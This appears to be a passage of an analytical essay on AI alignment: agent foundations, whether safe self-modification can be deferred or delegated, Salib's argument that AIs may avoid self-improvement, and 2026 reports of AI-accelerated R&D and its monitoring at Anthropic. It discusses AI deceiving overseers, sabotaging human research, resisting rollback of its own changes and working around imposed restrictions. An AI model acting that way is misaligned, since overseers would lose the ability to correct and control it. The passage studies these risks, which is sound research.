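Supporters of deconfusion compare working on alignment without such concepts to planning a flight to the Moon before the invention of calculus. The researcher John Wentworth uses statistical mechanics as an example for prediction. Without it, physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict little of interest.

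Much of the disagreement is about how much can be built on a theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of explanation on it, and imprecise if it supports at most one. They suggest economics as an example, where one could start from personal preferences and work up through trade and markets to inflation. Rohin Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise in this sense. The same doubt applies to arguments from AIXI. Someone might infer from its formula that an ideal agent seizes its reward channel, then that a trained planner would do so, and then that a particular safeguard will fail. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent.

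All of the four arguments except incidental utility include the claim that this research must come before other safety work. But none of them is an argument for studying unalterable agents first. The programme exists because its researchers thought models of such agents left too much out.

### Research without experiments

It is unclear how people can tell whether they have chosen the right simplification if they cannot build the agents they are studying. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its researchers want to understand something in the real world, but they work almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out which phenomena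 will follow. For example, they need to work out what fraction of AI systems will seek power and resources whatever their final goals.

Altair therefore thinks the field needs a better understanding of the information it already has. He cannot experiment on very powerful agents, because they do not exist and would be dangerous by default, and he thinks existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to explain. He wants the field to follow the example of computability theory. Once people had the right definition of computation, they could prove important results about computers without building any. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed.

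Altair had described Alan Turing as trying to understand computation to build better computers, but commenters recalled that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics. Altair replied that he was not very confident on this point. The theory did come before the machines, but the correction weakens the suggestion that people can set out to find a theory for a practical purpose and expect it to be as neat as Turing's.

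The longest objection was that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having a compact definition, and agency may be more like the many intuitive concepts that nobody has formalised. The critic added that humans and existing AI models are available for study. Whether they are well described as agents, and in which respects, is an empirical question that cannot be settled by proving theorems.

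Another commenter replied that thought experiments have produced many of science's basic concepts, including Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and discarded the ones that failed. Altair did not really disagree. He said he constantly asks whether his assumptions match reality and wants a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, he did not yet have a theory with strong claims to check.

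Simple models can already produce some predictions. A commenter reported that they had predicted large language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution, the prior behind AIXI. An experiment apparently confirmed this, though the commenter called the evidence very loose. The result supports AIXI's account of learning but is not evidence about what such a model would do if it could rewrite itself.

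The lack of suitable systems is becoming a weaker excuse for not running experiments on self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors may be far from the agents that worry Altair, but they rewrite their own code. Researchers could use them to test whether small errors in judging a rewrite accumulate over many rewrites, which cannot be tested on a fixed agent.

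## Whether self-modification can be left until later

Nobody knows how an imperfect agent could safely rewrite itself, but people may not need to know this before they build powerful AI. They could build an AI that doesn't rewrite itself, or leave the problem to an AI that is as good at research as they are, though each plan has its own requirements.

### A powerful AI that does not improve itself

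Yudkowsky calls the first plan "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI, or KANSI. In this scenario, the first AI powerful enough to change the world decisively runs on algorithms that people understand and does little or nothing to modify itself. Its advantage comes from something else, such as a very large computing cluster. For example, a company might use something like deep learning (the training of large neural networks) in its data centres to produce a system that can predict how proteins fold and build nanotechnology. Its builders would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve, and would not let it improve itself.

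Building an AI that never rewrites itself would make several problems much simpler. Its builders would not have to show that its goals would survive a rewrite. They could also limit its dangerous abilities more easily, because the AI would not edit the part that enforces the limit. It would also help with ontology identification, which means making a goal refer to the right things even if the AI comes to describe the world in different concepts. The AI would have fewer occasions to replace its concepts, although ordinary learning could still change them. With deep learning, however, the builders know only the training algorithm and may not understand what the trained network computes, so building the AI from known algorithms gives them less assurance than it seems to.

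An AI that does not modify itself forgoes whatever capability it could have gained by doing so, and nobody knows how much that is. Suppose a careful project avoids self-modification and makes its AI 1.5 times as capable each year. A rival's AI improves at the same rate for three years, then begins to improve itself and becomes 3 times as capable each year. If the decisive level of capability is 4 times the starting level, the rival reaches it about three months before the careful project. If it is 20 times the starting level, the rival reaches it nearly three years earlier. Other developers might agree to hold back for three months, but three years would take far more coordination. This uncertainty is one reason why MIRI did not restrict its research to designs that avoid self-modification.

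Designers can intend to build an AI that doesn't modify itself and still fail, because the AI might use whatever it finds around it to change how it thinks. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators to help them think. Suppose the gold robot's designers give it a slow planner and no access to its own code. If the robot can use a spare computer in the mine office, it can write a faster planner there and dig wherever that planner recommends. The robot's code stays the same, but its designers can no longer predict where it will dig by studying that code.

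The further an AI's way of thinking is from the one it would choose, the more closely its builders have to watch for such workarounds, and they may miss some. They may need a corrigible AI, which would accept the restriction instead of looking for a way round it. They would also want a design that gives the AI little reason to change how it thinks. To find one, they need to know what an agent would change about itself if it could. That is a question about reflective stability, so the scenario postpones only part of the problem.

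### Delegating the problem

Christiano's argument on Arbital allows AI to modify itself. He imagines an agent A that is considering whether to create an agent B, which could be a new design or a later version of A. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A wants what its designers want. Call their common utility function $U$.
2. A estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as its designers do.
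3. The expected value of $U$ if B exists is one of these quantities.
4. So A will not predictably overrate or underrate B, and it will give B's existence the right weight when it decides what to do.

This does not require A to be infallible. The gold robot that underestimated the risk of a faulty arm made a bad decision, but human engineers with the same information might have made it too. Christiano argues that people could not expect to do better by deciding in A's place. He concludes that researchers will probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can probably delegate it safely to a human-level AI. He would rather work on other parts of AI safety.

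Christiano puts the number of changes that A has to get right in the tens, since ten improvements of 30 per cent already multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold. Developers can combine many smaller edits into each change and test them together. A team that waits until its edits add up to a 30 per cent gain works, at worst, at $1/1.3$, or 77 per cent, of the speed it would have using each edit immediately. If progress is proportional to efficiency, each 30 per cent gain takes only about 14 per cent longer.

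Christiano also thinks small improvements are easy to supervise. If the new version of an AI is only slightly more productive, the old one can listen to its arguments and evaluate its finished work. He worries most about errors that give the new AI a motive to hide them. But an AI that deceives its overseers has to work out when deception would benefit it, and he expects overseers to be able to monitor that calculation. That would be hard with present neural networks, since nobody can reliably read their goals from their internal numbers.

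Safe and dangerous designs may also be so similar that a small programming mistake could turn a safe design into a dangerous one. Christiano replies that developers can look for a safe design whose close variants either don't work or are obviously malignant, so that an accidental change would not produce a successful deceiver. He doesn't show that such designs exist for very capable systems.

### Where delegation could fail

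The first reasoner may not share its designers' values. Suppose the gold robot's owners wanted silver. If the robot is an excellent judge of successors, it will choose ones that collect gold efficiently, which makes the mistake harder to correct. Christiano explicitly assumes shared values, so this does not refute him, but it means people have to align the first reasoner before they delegate anything to it. Even then, small errors in its choices could grow over many rewrites, as Tětek and colleagues showed.

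Competition could also force developers to use new systems before they have checked them. Suppose a laboratory takes three months to build a new version of its system and another month to check it. If each version speeds up building the next by 30 per cent but a check always takes a month, ten versions take about 22 months. A rival that skips the checks needs only about 12. The tenth version takes about nine days to build and a month to check, so the temptation to skip the check increases as development gets faster.

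Christiano answers that AI can speed up the checks too, because a system with human-level reasoning can also assess reliability at a human level. If checking speeds up as much as building, the careful laboratory needs about 16 months. Research done in advance that halved the checking time would save two of those months. Christiano's intuition is that such research is not very valuable, and he does not think anyone has made a strong case for it. Saving two months could still matter in a close race.

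The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown in AI development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed. A voluntary agreement would reduce the pressure to skip checks only for the developers that kept to it.

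A flaw in the first reasoner's standards of reasoning might also pass to its successors. Christiano expects accurate prediction to correct such flaws, but some flaws rarely affect predictions. Suppose a mining robot dismisses every argument about events it has never seen, such as a tunnel collapse. Tunnels almost never collapse, so it predicts each day's gold very well, and it approves a successor with the same habit because of that record. The flaw matters only when a tunnel collapses, and by then it may be too late to learn from it. Human designers can also make this mistake, so it counts against delegation only if they would notice flaws that the AI would miss.

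### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

A capable AI might postpone self-improvement without being told to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the usual reasons why people fear AI that is more capable than they are. Such an AI may have different goals, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. An AI that considers creating a more capable AI, or becoming one, runs the same risk. (Salib says that readers can take words such as "fear" as metaphors for how these systems would act.)

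According to the goal-preservation theorem, an agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself will refuse a change that would damage its goal. Salib considers an AI that cannot foresee those effects because it improves by further training. In his example, AI1 makes paper clips and aims to create a better system, AI2. AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its objective function, the formula that scored its performance in training. If the formula credits each system only with the clips it makes itself, AI2 becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.

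AI1 could instead connect both systems to a single running copy of the function, so that they always receive the same score. They could still want different things, because training can instil a goal that only correlated with a high score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while AI2 discovers that casting them is more efficient and learns to value casting, which AI1 would regard as a waste of metal.

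Salib gives a real case in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests. Each chest required a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. To give AI2 its own actual goals, AI1 would have to find them among billions of parameters, which is one of the main problems people face in aligning AI.

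The risk does not always outweigh the gain. Suppose the gold robot could retrain itself to bring in 0.9 per step instead of 0.6, starting at the next step. With probability $p$ the retrained robot still cares about gold, and otherwise it brings in none. Retraining is worth more than the 6 the robot expects from digging forever if

$$0.6 + 0.9 \times 9p > 6, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

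If retraining would raise the yield to 6 per step, a probability above one tenth would be enough. An AI with much to gain may therefore accept a risk that would deter one with less to gain.

Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with itself.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
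|---|---|---|
| Improving, recognising, aligning | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognising first, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align a successor | Low |
| Aligning first, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

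He thinks that recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and aligning a successor the hardest. An AI can recognise the risk if it knows that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs advanced knowledge of machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because apparently few of the capable AIs it could build would share its goals. The human evidence fits this ranking, since most people can follow the argument about risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

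If aligning AI turned out to be easier than improving it, that would be good for people, who can already improve AI and so should soon be able to align it. Salib therefore expects progress to level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

A race could push AI systems to improve themselves even if each would rather not. Salib thinks they might avoid such a race more easily than people can, because they could show each other their code or because there are only a few of them. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building better AI. A pause in AI improvement would give people time to work on alignment, but they would be sharing the world with systems already able and willing to deceive them. Readers of an earlier version also doubted that the arrangement would be stable.

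Those readers' main objection was that many improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. An AI could move to faster processors, add memory, acquire better information or train narrow programs as tools. It could make copies of itself that last for one task and cannot copy themselves. After gaining experience with such changes, it might make deeper ones safely. Salib replied that the safer changes are less likely to transform an AI's abilities, and that even a large increase in speed could alter its priorities.

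Another reader suggested making changes gradually and restoring a backup if the goals shifted. Salib answered that the changed AI would not want to go back. This is a serious problem if the AI controls the backup, but not if an unchanged version or a person does. His argument gives a trained AI a reason to be cautious about deep changes to how it thinks, but it does not show that the AI would stop at human level, because safer changes might take it much further.

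If Salib is right that aligning a successor is as hard for AI as for people, delegation also becomes less useful. A reasoner that shared our values might accurately judge every available successor and reject them all. That would be safe, but it would leave the problem unsolved while less careful developers went ahead.

### During a task

Within a single task, current language models are close to fixed-physics agents. Developers usually train a network first, then keep its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) constant while people use it. The network's output depends on the text it has received so far, much as a policy maps a history to an action. Within one session, the boundary between the model and its environment is also fairly clear, since text goes in and text or commands come out.

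In other respects, language models are unlike AIXI. They follow no explicit rule for comparing the expected value of actions. AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment, but a language model is part of the human world it deals with and is much smaller than that world. It also learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else. Theorems that assume a complete set of hypotheses therefore do not apply to it, even though its weights are fixed.

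No action in AIXI's world could change its policy, but a language model's weights are files on a computer. An agent that could run commands on that computer with the right permissions could overwrite them. Ordinary computer security prevents this, so treating the weights as fixed is accurate only as long as the security works.

### Between tasks

Many agents keep notes, tools or program code from one task to the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine edited its own code while its underlying model stayed frozen, and the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied refused fewer harmful requests as its memory filled up. The developers of such an agent can truthfully say that its network has not changed, even though its behaviour has.

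Developers can usually reverse such changes by clearing the memory or reinstalling the old code. An idealised self-modifying agent might prevent this, because its changes take effect immediately and it may have a reason to protect them. Present agents are closer to that model when they have more control over what they keep. KANSI's builders would face the same question, since an agent with fixed weights may gain much of its ability from tools it writes for itself.

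### From one generation to the next

Earlier models also influence the models that replace them. Developers may train a new model partly on people's conversations with an old one, if their privacy terms allow it, and they increasingly use models to do the research and write the code for the next generation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company, which makes the Claude models, says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

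Anthropic has already handed some of its work to AI, and it reports that its engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

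Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic reported these numbers itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories lack a standard method and that letting AI evaluate work produced by AI is risky.

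OpenAI has described a similar change. According to the Indian Express, it says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Willison (2026) considers a chart in OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* the best illustration of how widely the company's researchers took up coding agents in 2026. These are also OpenAI's own accounts of its work, and the AI researcher is still a goal.

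METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted an 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR's central estimate was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

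This estimate is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complex work.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. One explanation is that AI speeds up only some of the work. If it made half of the research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go

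$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could do no better than 2 until it also sped up the other half.

Employees may also overestimate the benefit. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI tools made them 3 times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gave tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

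None of this evidence shows a self-sustaining loop, in which each generation of AI builds a better one without people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. People remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. But METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

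Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation also depends on AI taking over the kinds of work it cannot yet do alone, which the benchmark scores do not measure directly.

Current AI development therefore fits neither idealised model well. Each network's weights are fixed while it is in use, but the company and its networks together form a system that modifies itself. People choose each network's successor, and more and more of the information they use comes from the networks they are replacing. An agent in the goal-preservation theorem would instead choose its own successor by calculating which one would best serve its goals.

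Some of the checking is already automated as well. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents at a time were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software examined their actions before they took effect and blocked more than 20,000 of the month's billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people received about 50 of the most urgent cases. Christiano's estimate of tens of changes applies to whole new versions, but each version now results from a vast number of smaller decisions, and people review almost none of them individually.

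Outsiders have even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Competition can therefore limit outside scrutiny even when a company invites it.

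Christiano does not expect mistakes to be catastrophic before AI does most of the work of designing AI, and by Anthropic's measure Claude led about a quarter of that work in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI's share of the work keeps growing at its recent rate, people may have little time left to study self-modification before they depend on AI to study it for them.
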